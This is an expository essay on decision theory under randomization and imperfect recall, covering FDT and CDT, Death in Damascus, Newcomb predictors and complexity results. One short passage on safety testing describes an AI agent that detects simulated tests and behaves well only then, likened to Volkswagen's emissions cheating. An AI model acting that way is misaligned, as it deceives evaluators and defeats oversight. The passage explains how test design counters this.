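As in the choice between $10 and $20, an agent with labels has to choose her actions for the two observations together. Let a be the probability of choosing A on seeing 1, and b the probability of choosing A on seeing 2. The value is 10a(1 − b) + 10b(1 − a). At a = b = 1/2 this is $5, and changing either probability alone makes no difference. The agent does better only if she raises one and lowers the other.

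An agent can safely adjust one probability at a time if each probability's effect on the value never depends on the others. A function with this property is *affine*, meaning that it is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each probability. The value is affine in both the million-dollar twin dilemma (1,000 + 999,000p) and counterfactual mugging (100 + 4,950q). Some deterministic policy always maximizes an affine value, although other policies may tie with it.

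In the problem with the labelled copies, the value contains a multiplied by b, so the agent has to choose a and b together, but she doesn't need to randomize. The driver's value contains p multiplied by itself, which is why randomizing can be strictly better.

Work on UDT 1.01, a later variant of the theory, uses affineness to look for environments simple enough for the first version of UDT. It requires the probability of the next observation after each history to be an affine function of the agent's policy. To describe such an environment, one has to specify only how a change at each decision point affects what happens elsewhere, instead of listing the consequences of every whole policy. With a fixed number of possible observations at each step, the description then grows exponentially with the number of steps rather than doubly exponentially.

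But the agent's expected utility can still fail to be affine. In the Surprise Game, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. She gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the probability that it is prepared equals her own probability p of fighting. Each of these probabilities is affine in p. Multiplying them along a history gives a value of

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

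The best policy is to fight with probability 1/4, which is worth 0.5625. Always playing safe is worth 0.5, and always fighting is worth 0.

UDT 1.01 handles such cases by approximation, since a short enough stretch of a curve is close to a straight line. The agent estimates its own policy, works out which action it would be better to take slightly more often, and takes that action. In the Surprise Game, an agent that thinks it fights less than a quarter of the time will fight, and one that thinks it fights more than that will play safe. If it predicts its own behavior well, its estimate should settle near 1/4, and it will be unable to tell in advance which action it will take, so in effect it randomizes without a coin. This procedure leads to a policy that no small change can improve, though a larger change might.

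### Finding the best policy

The examples so far need only a little calculus, but *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) proves that larger problems are much harder. The ex ante value is a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities, and its degree is at most the largest number of decisions in any one history. Conversely, any polynomial in such probabilities is the ex ante value of some decision problem with imperfect recall. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as maximizing a polynomial, which can have many separate peaks.

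Tewolde and colleagues ask whether any policy reaches a given target value. A computer can answer this efficiently for agents who remember everything. With imperfect recall the problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved it efficiently in every case would also solve many problems that have no known efficient solution. It remains NP-hard even if the agent has only one possible observation and no history is longer than three steps. Even a general method for efficiently approximating the best value to any desired accuracy would contradict a standard conjecture.

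The need to randomize only partly explains why the problem is hard. The problem is also NP-hard when no observation recurs, even though some deterministic policy must then be optimal, because the agent may still have to coordinate its actions across a great many observations, as it did with the two actions for the labelled copies. Randomization adds a further difficulty because the optimal probabilities can be irrational numbers, which a computer cannot write as exact fractions.

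One response is to settle for less than the best policy. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes two weaker standards. In an "EDT equilibrium", the agent cannot gain by changing her probabilities for one observation, if the change applies wherever that observation occurs. In a "CDT equilibrium", she cannot gain by changing what she does on a single occasion. For a single agent, computers can efficiently find approximate equilibria of both kinds if the required precision is not too high and, in the EDT case, the number of actions is fixed. But an equilibrium can be much worse than the best policy. In the example of the experimenter who offered $10 or $20, "always take $10" is an EDT equilibrium even though "always take $20" pays twice as much.

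Adding an opponent also takes the problem outside Isbell's result. Tewolde and colleagues describe a soccer player who picks a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks, when she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match. No observation recurs, but if she always picks the same side, the goalkeeper will dive that way. If she tosses a coin each time, her choices fail to match half the time. The game has no equilibrium in policies that randomize separately at each choice. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) note that the usual guarantee of an equilibrium does not hold for such policies when players can forget. A one-time mixture over "left both times" and "right both times" would restore the equilibrium, but Tewolde and colleagues exclude it because it would give the player a form of memory.

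In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues tested algorithms on 61 problems generated for the study. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, failed on all but tiny instances. The most successful method was regret matching, which keeps a running total for each action of how much better that action would have done than the agent's current probabilities, then sets the new probabilities in proportion to the positive totals. It was often orders of magnitude faster than standard gradient methods and found policies that were at least as good. Like those methods, it is designed to find only a CDT equilibrium.

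### Why AI agents might face these problems

Research on imperfect recall is relevant to AI partly because forgetting can be a design choice. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) describe a recommendation system installed on many people's phones, which run for a day without contacting the developer. Under a deterministic policy, every phone shows the same content, so the developer learns very little about the alternatives. If each phone chooses at random independently, the developer can compare them. However, a deterministic policy that used serial numbers would work just as well, for example by showing one thing on even-numbered phones and another on odd-numbered ones.

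Labels are harder to get when the forgetting is deliberate. Tewolde and colleagues borrow the example of a driving assistant that takes over whenever the human driver makes a serious error. Each time, it has to judge how good the driver is, but privacy rules forbid it to store information about that person, including a count of its earlier interventions.

Safety testing gives developers another reason to withhold labels. A developer or regulator may test an AI agent in a simulation before deployment. If the agent could tell the simulation from the real world, it could behave well only during the test. The 2026 paper compares this to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests. A useful test therefore has to give the agent the same observations it would receive in deployment, and the agent must not remember whether it has already been through a simulation. Under these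 conditions, the same observation recurs within a single history, so the agent's best policy may be randomized.

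## Why is the correlation placed at the distribution and not at the draw?

Randomizing helped in those problems because each copy made its own draw. The calculations assumed that when the agent considers a different probability, every copy's probability changes with hers, but that a different draw by one copy would not change the others' draws. Both assumptions are easiest to check on a graph.

### The dependence graph

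For the twins, the graph starts with one node for the output of their decision function, a probability p of cooperating. Arrows run from it to the agent's act and her twin's. Each act also has an arrow from a private source of randomness, which supplies a number between 0 and 1, Z₁ for the agent and Z₂ for the twin. Each twin cooperates if her number is less than p, and the two acts together determine the payoffs.

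Suppose p is 0.9, Z₁ is 0.95 and Z₂ is 0.80, so the agent defects and her twin cooperates. If the function had returned 0.7 instead, the twin would have defected too, because 0.80 is not less than 0.7. But if Z₁ had been 0.30, only the agent's act would have been different, because no chain of arrows leads from Z₁ to the twin.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a rule that supports drawing the graph this way. When an FDT agent imagines choosing differently, she should imagine changes in "all and only those things that subjunctively depend on the output" of her procedure. If she changed her own probability and held her twin's fixed, she would leave out her twin's probability, which also depends on the output. If she assumed that her twin would draw whatever she drew, she would include too much, since the twin's draw also depends on Z₂, which the function does not compute. Yudkowsky and Soares also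 say that a CDT agent intervenes on a token, which is one particular act, such as a single draw in one room, while an FDT agent intervenes on the type.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) contains a graph of this kind for the absent-minded driver. An influence diagram shows decisions, chance events and payoffs as nodes. A mechanised diagram adds a node for whatever governs each of them, so every decision has a parent node holding its action probabilities. The driver makes two decisions, one at each exit, but both have the same parent. Each arrow from that parent stands for an independent draw from its distribution, so the graph does not need separate nodes for the noise.

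Two decisions can share a parent in these diagrams only if they have the same available actions and the same possible observations, as the twins' decisions do. If someone forgets what she chose the first time but knows that she is now choosing for the second time, her two decisions have separate parents, and she can set different probabilities for each.

Fox and colleagues diagram the one-time mixture differently. They add a decision before the others, with an arrow to each, so that an earlier draw links the later acts.

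Sharing a node for the probabilities is still not enough to make the twins cooperate, because "changing the policy" can mean two things. MacDermott and colleagues imagine twins that are programs compiled from the same source code. Changing the physical result of compiling one program would leave the other as it was, but if the code had compiled differently in every case, both would change. FDT considers the second kind of change. An agent who chooses a probability but considers the first kind still defects, because she holds her twin's probability fixed.

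Another reason MacDermott and colleagues link predictions to the agent's rule instead of her act is to avoid a loop in the graph. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, she sees the result of the prediction before she acts, so her act can depend on it. If the prediction also depended on her act, each would depend on the other. An agent who took one box only when the million was missing would then falsify every prediction. There is no loop if the prediction depends on what her rule prescribes for a full box.

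### Three placements compared

The 5-2-1-0 game shows how much the placement matters. Suppose first that there is no link, so the agent holds her twin's probability of cooperating fixed at some value q. Her expected payoff is 2q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + 2q, so she sets p to 0. Her twin does the same, and each gets 1.

Now suppose the agent assumes that her twin's draw will always match hers. If she cooperates with probability p, she gets 2 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, so her expected payoff is 1 + p. This is highest at p = 1, so she cooperates for certain and gets 2.

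If she links only the probabilities, she uses the formula for independent draws, 1 + 3p − 2p², and cooperates with probability 3/4.

| Link between the twins | Value the agent assigns to p | Her choice | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 4q − (1 + 2q)p | p = 0 | 1 |
| Between draws | 1 + p | p = 1 | 2 |
| Between probabilities | 1 + 3p − 2p² | p = 3/4 | 2.125 |

The agent who links the draws correctly values certain cooperation at 2, because two twins who always cooperate can't differ. But she wrongly values p = 3/4 at only 1.75, which makes it look worse than certain cooperation.

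| Agent and twin | Payoff to agent | Probability if draws always match | Probability if draws are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 3/4 | 9/16 |
| Agent cooperates, twin defects | 0 | 0 | 3/16 |
| Agent defects, twin cooperates | 5 | 0 | 3/16 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| **Expected payoff** | | 1.75 | 2.125 |

With private randomness, the twins act differently 3/8 of the time, and the agent then averages 2.5. The score of 1.75 omits those cases and divides their probability equally between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which average 1.5, so it is too low by 3/8 × (2.5 − 1.5) = 0.375.

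In any symmetric game with two actions, the error from wrongly linking the draws is p(1 − p) multiplied by the sum of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs minus the sum of the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the 5-2-1-0 game, this difference between the sums is (5 + 0) − (2 + 1) = 2. In Yudkowsky and Soares's original dilemma, both sums are $1,001,000, so the error is zero for every p. Linking the draws and linking the probabilities both give an expected payoff of 1,000 + 999,000p dollars. The best-known example in the FDT literature therefore cannot be used to determine which placement is right.

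The two placements give different answers in other problems. If exactly one of two copies must act, an agent who links their draws concludes that they can't succeed, though with private coins they succeed half the time. An absent-minded driver who links his two draws values continuing with probability p at p, so he always continues to the motel, worth 1, and misses a policy worth 4/3.

### When the copies share a seed

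Linking the draws is correct when the twins share a source of randomness. Suppose both twins read the same random number Z, their *seed*. The graph now has one source of noise with an arrow to each act. Both twins cooperate if Z is less than p, and otherwise both defect. The formula 1 + p is then correct, and the twins do best by cooperating with certainty.

The seed is best treated as another input to the function, like an observed coin flip, which makes the function deterministic. Two instances in the same situation must therefore act the same way if they share a seed, but they may act differently if their seeds differ.

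When programs share a seed, it also matters which seeds lead to which act. One program might cooperate when Z is below 1/2 and another when Z is 1/2 or more, so that each cooperates half the time. With a shared seed, they would never do the same thing, though with private seeds this difference would not affect anyone's expected payoff. Exact copies avoid this problem because they use the same rule for turning seeds into acts.

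The twins might have both shared and private randomness. Fox and colleagues allow for this with "behavioural mixtures", in which an agent first draws a randomized policy and then draws afresh from it at each decision. In the 5-2-1-0 game, the twins could use a shared coin to choose between two values of p and then make private draws. Their expected payoff would be an average of two values of 1 + 3p − 2p², neither of which can exceed 2.125, the value at p = 3/4. They would therefore do at least as well by ignoring the shared coin and always using p = 3/4.

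An example from Cooper and colleagues shows how shared draws can hurt an agent. The agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or she can take neither and pay nothing. A predictor has already simulated her once. If the simulation took a box, the predictor put $3 in the other one. If it took neither, the predictor put the $3 in a box chosen at random.

If the agent and the simulation draw independently, she should always take a box, choosing each with probability 1/2. She picks the one with the money half the time, so she gains $1.50 − $1 = $0.50 on average. If their draws always match, she picks the empty box whenever she pays, so her best policy is to take neither. Changing only the source of randomness reverses the advice. Matching draws also prevent Cooper and colleagues from getting CDT to recommend the best ex ante policy by adjusting the agent's beliefs about whether she is the simulation.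 A CDT agent who gives some credence to being real thinks she should take a box, whatever she believes about the simulation's draw.

Shared draws can also help. *Cached correlated randomization* discusses a game Wichardt proposed in 2008, in which two copies of Alice each choose one of two coffee shops without communicating. Alice gets 5 if the copies meet, but loses 1 if her enemy Bob goes to the shop where they meet. Bob's payoff is the negative of hers.

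| Alice's policy | Chance the copies meet | Chance Bob finds them there | Alice's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same shop | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A private fair coin for each copy | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| One shared fair coin | 1 | 1/2 | 4.5 |

The table assumes that Bob knows Alice's policy but not how any coin lands. UDT 1.1 does not give the copies a shared coin, and without one the game has no equilibrium, as with the soccer player who forgets which side she picked. Under the post's remedy, an agent who expects such games generates a long list of random numbers in advance and keeps it in memory. Her later copies will all have the list, so they can use the same entry. A comment below the post describes a pseudorandom method that starts from the date and time and is simple enough to do in one's head. The copies would then not need the list, but if Bob learned the method, he could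 do the same calculation and wait at the right shop.

Sharing can also be partial. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) defines a game partly by which players can see which dice. In its main example, three teammates and an opponent called the Devil each say "heads" or "tails", and the team wins if all four match. The Devil knows the team's strategy but can't see its dice. The team's best chance of winning is 1/8 if each player has a private die, and 1/2 if all three see the same one.

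Suppose instead that each pair of teammates shares a die, so there are three dice and each player sees two. Each die shows a number between 0 and 1. Each player says "heads" if both visible numbers are at least 0.347, and "tails" otherwise. They all say "heads" when all three dice reach this threshold, which has probability 0.653³, or about 0.278. They all say "tails" when at least two dice are below it, which has the same probability. The team therefore wins about 27.8% of the time whatever the Devil says, and Brice and colleagues prove that no strategy does better.

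Under this rule, each player says "heads" about 43% of the time. All three would say "heads" about 8% of the time if their draws were independent, and about 43% of the time if their draws always matched. The true figure lies in between, and calculating it requires knowing how much the players' dice overlap as well as each player's probability.

### Testing the rule on pseudorandom numbers

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that turns a seed into numbers that look random. Anyone with the seed and the program can reproduce them. Two copies of a program that uses such a generator act alike if they have the same seed, but they can act differently if their seeds differ, even though nothing in either copy is really random.

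A toy generator takes a seed from 0 to 15, multiplies it by 5, adds 3, and returns the remainder after dividing by 16. Each of the sixteen seeds produces a different number from 0 to 15. Each twin in the 5-2-1-0 game cooperates if her number is below 12. This happens for 12 of the 16 seeds, so she cooperates with probability 3/4 if all seeds are equally likely. For example, a seed of 7 gives 6, so she cooperates, while a seed of 2 gives 13, so she defects.

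| How the seeds are related | Both cooperate | Twins differ | Both defect | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same seed | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1.75 |
| Independent seeds | 9/16 | 3/8 | 1/16 | 2.125 |
| One seed is the other plus 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2.25 |

(In the last row, seeds above 15 start again from 0.)

The first two rows reproduce the scores for linked draws and linked probabilities. In both cases, the twins run identical code, and there is no physical randomness once the seeds are set. The draws are correlated only when the twins share a seed rather than having independent seeds.

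The last row shows that different seeds are not always independent. When the seeds are 8 apart, so are the numbers, and the twins never both defect. They can do better still by cooperating only on numbers below 8. Then exactly one of them cooperates each time, and each averages 2.5. The fixed gap between the seeds gives the twins different inputs whose relation they know in advance, as the labels "1" and "2" did for Dai's copies.

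An agent may not know which row she is in. Copying a running program normally copies the state of its generator too, so the copies will draw the same numbers until at least one of them gets a fresh seed. Suppose the agent thinks that she and her twin share a seed with probability s, and otherwise have independent ones. Her expected payoff is

s(1 + p) + (1 − s)(1 + 3p − 2p²).

For s below 1/2, this is highest at p = (3 − 2s) / (4 − 4s). If s is 0, she should cooperate with probability 3/4, as before. If s is 1/4, the best probability is 5/6. If s is 1/2 or more, she should cooperate for certain. She can choose without first settling where the link is, by weighting each formula by how likely it is to apply.

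### How to read "lock-step"

Soares and Levinstein write that instances of the same function "move in subjunctive lock-step", meaning that if one copy were to output a on input T, the others would too. Applied to individual draws, this seems to rule out independent randomization, but whether it does depends on what counts as the output a and the input T.

If the output is a probability, the statement is true as it stands. If one twin's function returned 3/4, the other's would too. If the output is an act and T includes the seed, the statement is still true, but it covers only instances with the same seed. If the output is an act and T leaves out a private seed, the statement is false, because one twin can draw "cooperate" while the other draws "defect", even though both have the same T.

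Soares and Levinstein's treatment of chance fits the readings in which the coin is truly random. In Random Coin, Death's copy of the function returns "randomize" whenever the agent's does, but the output doesn't include how the coin lands. They also write that Death's choice and the agent's are robustly correlated "barring randomness". Another coin in their paper, called "pseudo-random", is closer to a shared seed. It looks patternless to the agent, but Death knows how it will land.

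### What else would change?

The graph for the twins was easy to draw because they run the same function by assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares call the general task of finding such graphs "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and warn that Pearl's methods may not be adequate for it.

The 5-2-1-0 game illustrates the difficulty. The twins' function returns 3/4 because 1 + 3p − 2p² is highest there. To score p = 1/2, the agent has to suppose that the same function, given the same payoffs, returned 1/2. That might require different arithmetic, in which case every other calculation could change too, including the one that gives the value of p = 1/2. Or it might require a mistake in the function, which would then no longer be the function she runs. With the graph, she avoids asking how the function could have returned 1/2 by cutting off whatever led to its output and recomputing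 only what lies downstream. No accepted theory explains why that is the right place to cut, or which other things in the world belong downstream.

Soares and Levinstein add that there is no full theory of when two different algorithms are similar enough to covary. Randomized policies make this harder to judge from behavior. Suppose another player cooperates with probability 3/4 because her programmer liked that number. Her play would look the same as that of a twin who computed 3/4 with the agent's own function, since both would cooperate at the same rate and with independent draws. But if that function had returned 1/2, only the twin's probability would have changed.

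Experiments can help with a causal graph. MacDermott and colleagues describe a trial in which an outsider randomly assigns actions or whole decision rules to agents similar to oneself and records what happens. But giving one twin a new rule would show only what happens when that twin changes, not what would happen if the twins' shared function had returned something else. Nobody can make a function return a different value for the same input.

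Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may turn out to be contradictions, and that people have some ability to notice when others are predicting them. An FDT agent also needs to know only how particular copies and predictors would respond if her function returned something else, not a general theory of impossible suppositions. If they are exact copies with private seeds, their probabilities would change but their seeds would not. The answer is much less clear for a player who only partly resembles her.

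## What changes when a predictor can or cannot foresee the draw?

A predictor usually acts before the agent draws, so the value of a randomized policy depends on whether the predictor could foresee the action itself, only the probabilities, or something in between. Much of the debate about this concerns stories in which the predictor is Death.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced Death in Damascus in 1978. In Soares and Levinstein's version, as in Random Coin, the agent gains $1,000 if she and Death end up in different cities. But she cannot buy a coin, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1. Death chose his city yesterday by predicting hers, and he predicts perfectly.

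The FDT agent reasons that Death made his prediction by running her decision function. If it returned "stay", he would be in Damascus and she would get $0. If it returned "flee", he would be in Aleppo and she would get −$1. So she stays, and dies without spending $1 to flee.

The CDT agent holds Death's location fixed. Let q be her probability that he is in Damascus. Staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − q) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × q − $1. But q depends on what she expects to do. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, then q is 0.9, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. That inclines her to flee, but as she grows more confident of fleeing, q falls and staying starts to look better. The options are equal only when q is 0.5005, where each seems to be worth $499.50.

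Soares and Levinstein assume that she then tosses a mental coin with that bias. Death foresees the result, so she dies either way, and just under half the time she also pays for the journey.

### A coin that Death cannot foresee

Random Coin, from Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014), makes the journey free and adds a merchant who sells a coin for $1. Death cannot foresee how the coin will land.

| Option | Value to the FDT agent | Value to the CDT agent |
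|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000 × (1 − q) |
| Flee | $0 | $1,000 × q |
| Buy the coin | $499 | $499 |

Both agents value the coin at $499, because it gives an even chance of survival wherever Death is waiting, but they value the alternatives differently. For the FDT agent, staying and fleeing both mean certain death, so she would pay anything up to $500 for the coin. For the CDT agent, the values of staying and fleeing add up to $1,000 whatever q is, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more and she never buys the coin. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* confirms this with Ahmed's original payoffs: no assignment of probabilities to Death's location makes the coin better than both staying and fleeing, however small its price.

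The CDT agent's $500 seems to conflict with her other beliefs. She is certain that she will die if she doesn't buy the coin, yet she thinks that staying would give her an even chance of surviving. These beliefs are consistent if "would" is causal, because she doesn't know which city Death is in and her choice of city wouldn't affect where he is. Soares and Levinstein call this cold comfort, since she knows that she will never collect the $500.

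*Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin, but offers a related problem without a coin, Death on Olympus, in which no standard version gives the answer the paper favors. The agent can stay, flee for free, or pay to climb Mount Olympus. Dying on the mountain lets her talk with the gods, which leaves her $500 ahead after the cost of the climb, while surviving there leaves her $1 behind. Wherever Death is, both cities are causally better than the mountain, so a CDT agent never climbs. An FDT agent expects Death to be wherever she goes, so she compares $500 on Olympus with $0 in either city, and climbs. The theories disagree about the same dependence as in the coin problem.

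### A coin that Death can foresee

Suppose the merchant's coin is only pseudorandom, so Death knows in advance how it will land and waits in the city it will send her to. The coin still gives her a 50% chance of going to each city, but no chance of avoiding Death, so buying it loses her $1. This is the same as the shared-seed case, with Death as the other party who can read the seed.

Partial foresight lowers the most she should pay for the coin. Suppose Death foresees the coin's result with probability f and otherwise guesses. She survives with probability (1 − f)/2, so buying the coin is worth $500 × (1 − f) − $1, which is positive when f is below 0.998. Even a coin that Death foresees 99% of the time is worth $1, because she is certain to die without it.

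An agent with a private source of randomness doesn't need the merchant, because she can adopt a policy of fleeing with probability p. If Death predicts by drawing once, independently, from the same policy, they end up in different cities with probability 2p(1 − p). If he reads p and goes to the likelier city, she survives with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. At p = 0.9, her policy is worth $180 in the first case and $100 in the second. In both cases, p = 1/2 is best and worth $500.

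### The causal theorists' replies

Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce answer such problems by looking at where deliberation ends. The agent notices which option currently looks better, becomes more confident that she will take it, updates her beliefs about Death, and compares the options again. In the original story, this process can end in an equilibrium where staying and fleeing look equally good to her.

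According to *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019), Joyce argues that an agent must use all the relevant information she can get for free. Her deliberation keeps supplying such information until she reaches equilibrium, so she should not act on her evaluations before then. At equilibrium, she may take any option that ties for best. In Random Coin, q is 1/2 at equilibrium, so she may stay or flee, but she may not buy the coin, because it is worth $1 less than either.

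Arntzenius requires a rational agent to be at equilibrium from the start. His motive is the maxim in *No Regrets* (2007) that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. According to Soares and Levinstein, he thinks that at equilibrium CDT tells the agent only what to believe about her act, but Armendt reads him as telling her to perform a mixed act whose probabilities match those beliefs.

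Armendt drops the requirement that deliberation reach equilibrium. On his view, CDT endorses whichever act is best by the agent's beliefs when she acts, and since deliberation may take time and effort, she can often just pick. This answers the complaint that CDT's advice keeps changing, because advice may reasonably change as new information arrives. But CDT still can't recommend the coin, because the coin is never the best option at any moment.

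The blog post *Dicing with death* defends CDT by examining the tie-breaker that Ahmed's story leaves in the background. If the agent reaches equilibrium undecided, something other than deliberation must break the tie, and from her point of view that is itself a chance device. Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee the tie-breaker but not the coin. The post considers all four combinations. With the amounts from Random Coin, the results are as follows.

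| What Death can foresee | CDT agent, left undecided | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $500 | $499, if she buys the coin |
| The coin only | $500 | $0, if she goes straight to a city |
| The tie-breaker only | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

The first two rows seem to count against EDT only because she cannot choose to be undecided. If she could adopt a randomized policy whose draws were as hard to foresee as the tie-breaker, she too would get $500 without buying anything.

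For Ahmed's own case, in the third row, the post denies that CDT recommends indecision. An undecided agent there is sure to die, so staying, fleeing and buying the coin all look better to her than remaining undecided. She cannot settle on the coin either, because once she is certain that she will buy it, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and going straight to one of them would save her $1. Whether she picks an option or remains undecided, she has a reason to change her mind.

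The post makes that conclusion easier to accept by supposing that anyone who uses the coin loses both arms. Someone confident that she will toss such a coin should notice that walking to Aleppo would give her the same chance of living and let her keep her arms. But the post also suggests ranking the unstable states by how well the agent can expect to do while in each one, and deciding to randomize then ranks first. This is close to how an FDT agent scores the options to begin with.

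Lu defends the CDT agent's refusal to buy the coin. Lu argues that the story is incomplete until it explains how Death can foresee every human choice but not a coin toss, and that once this is explained, the intuition in favor of buying becomes much less clear. Soares and Levinstein explain it by having Death run a copy of the agent's decision procedure, which does not include the coin. That accounts for Death's limits, so Lu's objection has to target the claim that the agent should treat the copy's output as depending on her own.

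### Three predictors for Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the best policy depends on whether the predictor samples from the agent's probabilities or reads them, which made no difference against Death. In the standard version, one box holds $1,000 and an opaque box may hold $1,000,000. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Let p be her probability of taking only the opaque box, or "one-boxing".

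Suppose first that the predictor runs her policy once and fills the box if that run one-boxes. The box is then full with probability p. She also collects the $1,000 whenever her own draw is to take both, which has probability 1 − p. Her policy is worth

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000 + 999,000p,

so she should one-box with certainty. This is the formula for the million-dollar twin dilemma, with the predictor's run in the place of the twin.

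A predictor who could foresee her actual draw would give her the same expected payoff as one who samples. She would get $1,000,000 with probability p, when she one-boxes, and $1,000 with probability 1 − p, when she takes both boxes. Foresight would change only the spread of outcomes. With sampling, she sometimes gets nothing and sometimes gets $1,001,000, and neither can happen if the predictor sees the draw.

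Suppose the predictor directly reads p, the agent's probability of one-boxing, and fills the box whenever p is at least 1/2. If p is lower, the agent can expect no more than $1,000. Otherwise, she is sure of the million and expects another $1,000 × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. Her best policy is therefore to toss a fair coin, with an expected value of $1,000,500.

If the rule is instead that p must exceed 1/2, no policy maximizes her expected utility. One-boxing with probability 0.51 has an expected value of $1,000,490, and 0.501 raises it to $1,000,499. She can always get closer to $1,000,500 by moving p closer to 1/2, but at 1/2 itself the box is empty and she expects $500. If she stops at 0.501, she is only $1 short of the $1,000,500 limit.

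Robert Nozick, who published the problem in 1969, describes a harsher predictor in a footnote, one who leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes. One-boxing with certainty is worth $1,000,000, taking both boxes with certainty is worth $1,000, and one-boxing with any probability p in between is worth $1,000 × (1 − p). The value jumps at p = 1 here too, but she can adopt the policy that attains the highest value, so she should one-box with certainty.

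A CDT agent takes both boxes whichever predictor she faces, because the contents are already settled and the second box adds $1,000. She gets $1,000 either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that causal theorists usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can grant that a rational person would prepare for it by cultivating a disposition to one-box, and still call the act irrational. They could say the same about a disposition to one-box half the time.

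The jump at 1/2 requires a predictor who can tell 0.5 from 0.4999. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, doubt that such predictors will be common. Someone with an agent's source code may be unable to extract its exact probabilities, but can estimate them by running the code repeatedly and counting its choices. If the number of runs is fixed, the policy's expected value changes smoothly with p, so a best policy always exists. For example, the predictor might make several independent runs and fill the box if more than half of them one-box.

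| What the predictor does | Best p | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 3 runs | 0.9998 | $1,000,000.08 |
| 101 runs | 0.70 | $1,000,287 |
| Reads p, fills the box if it is at least 1/2 | 0.5 | $1,000,500 |

With three runs, randomizing beats certain one-boxing by about eight cents. With more runs, the agent can move her probability of one-boxing closer to 1/2 with little risk that the count goes against her.

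### Is it fair to reward a probability?

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem unfair if it directly rewards or punishes agents for their decision procedure. One example is a predictor who pays exactly those agents who follow the rule "choose whatever comes first in the alphabet". They consider it fair to reward or punish agents for predictions about their actions, and they defend Newcomb's problem on that ground. A predictor who responds to p is harder to classify, since p is neither a procedure nor an action.

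The case for calling the predictor fair is that an agent who can randomize chooses a probability, just as an agent who can't randomize chooses an action. That probability is a fact about her behavior because it governs how often she would take one box. Her use of floating-point numbers or her regret about the $1,000 is not a fact about her behavior. By the same distinction, a penalty for tossing a coin would be unfair if she tossed it only to decide which option to evaluate first and the toss made no difference to what she did.

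On the opposing view, a predictor may use only the agent's output, meaning her action or, if she randomizes, a finite number of sample draws. Responding to a prediction that she will randomize is then no more legitimate than responding to a prediction that she will use UDT. Any theory does badly against a predictor invented to punish its users, so such cases show little about the theory. The restriction also keeps the value of a policy continuous in its probabilities, at least for ordinary numerical utilities, which rules out the version of Newcomb's problem that has no best policy. But it partly reflects a preference for tractable mathematics. People can sometimes predict that someone will randomize, and a theory that ignored such predictions could do badly when the stakes were high.

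Yudkowsky and Soares's wording seems to fit the more permissive view better. If nobody can foresee a draw, the most accurate prediction of the agent's resulting action is a probability, just as a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is a prediction about the weather. A predictor who fills the box when that probability reaches 1/2 is therefore acting on a prediction about her action.

Nozick's predictor passes the same test if he responds only to p, although the result is severe. An agent who one-boxes with probability 0.999999 would almost certainly one-box in all of a thousand trials, yet she would find the box empty every time. The predictor fails the test if he responds instead to her use of a coin, whatever probabilities result, because he is then punishing her method of choosing.

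Causal theorists have versions of these penalties too. Armendt describes one from Paul Weirich, in which Death would know if the man used a mixed strategy and would depart from his schedule to find him wherever he was. Randomizing would then cause the man's death, so a CDT agent would also avoid it. Armendt regards such penalties as an outside restriction on the agent's options. He also warns against "solving" a problem by adding a coin that the original story didn't include.

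In another version, from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but his sister immediately kills anyone who ends up unsure what to do. The obvious course is to commit to one city, even though neither choice is *ratifiable*, meaning that neither still looks best if we suppose the agent has decided on it. The sister's rule is easier to call unfair than Nozick's because she reacts to a state of mind. Two people who both stay in Damascus can meet different fates if only one of them was sure of staying.

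### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

Bell and colleagues generalize these stories in a model called the *Newcomblike decision process*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's reward and next situation depend on its current situation and action. In a Newcomblike process, they can also depend directly on the policy, including the probabilities of actions the agent didn't take. Their example is a self-driving car. Driving carefully for a single day may prevent accidents and add little travel time. But if other drivers learn that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut in front of them, making the careful policy slower and less safe than the one-day trial suggested.

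Bell and colleagues study agents that keep a running estimate of each action's value and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such an agent settles on a policy, keeps exploring, and ends up with accurate estimates, the policy must be ratifiable, which means that every action the policy uses has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy.

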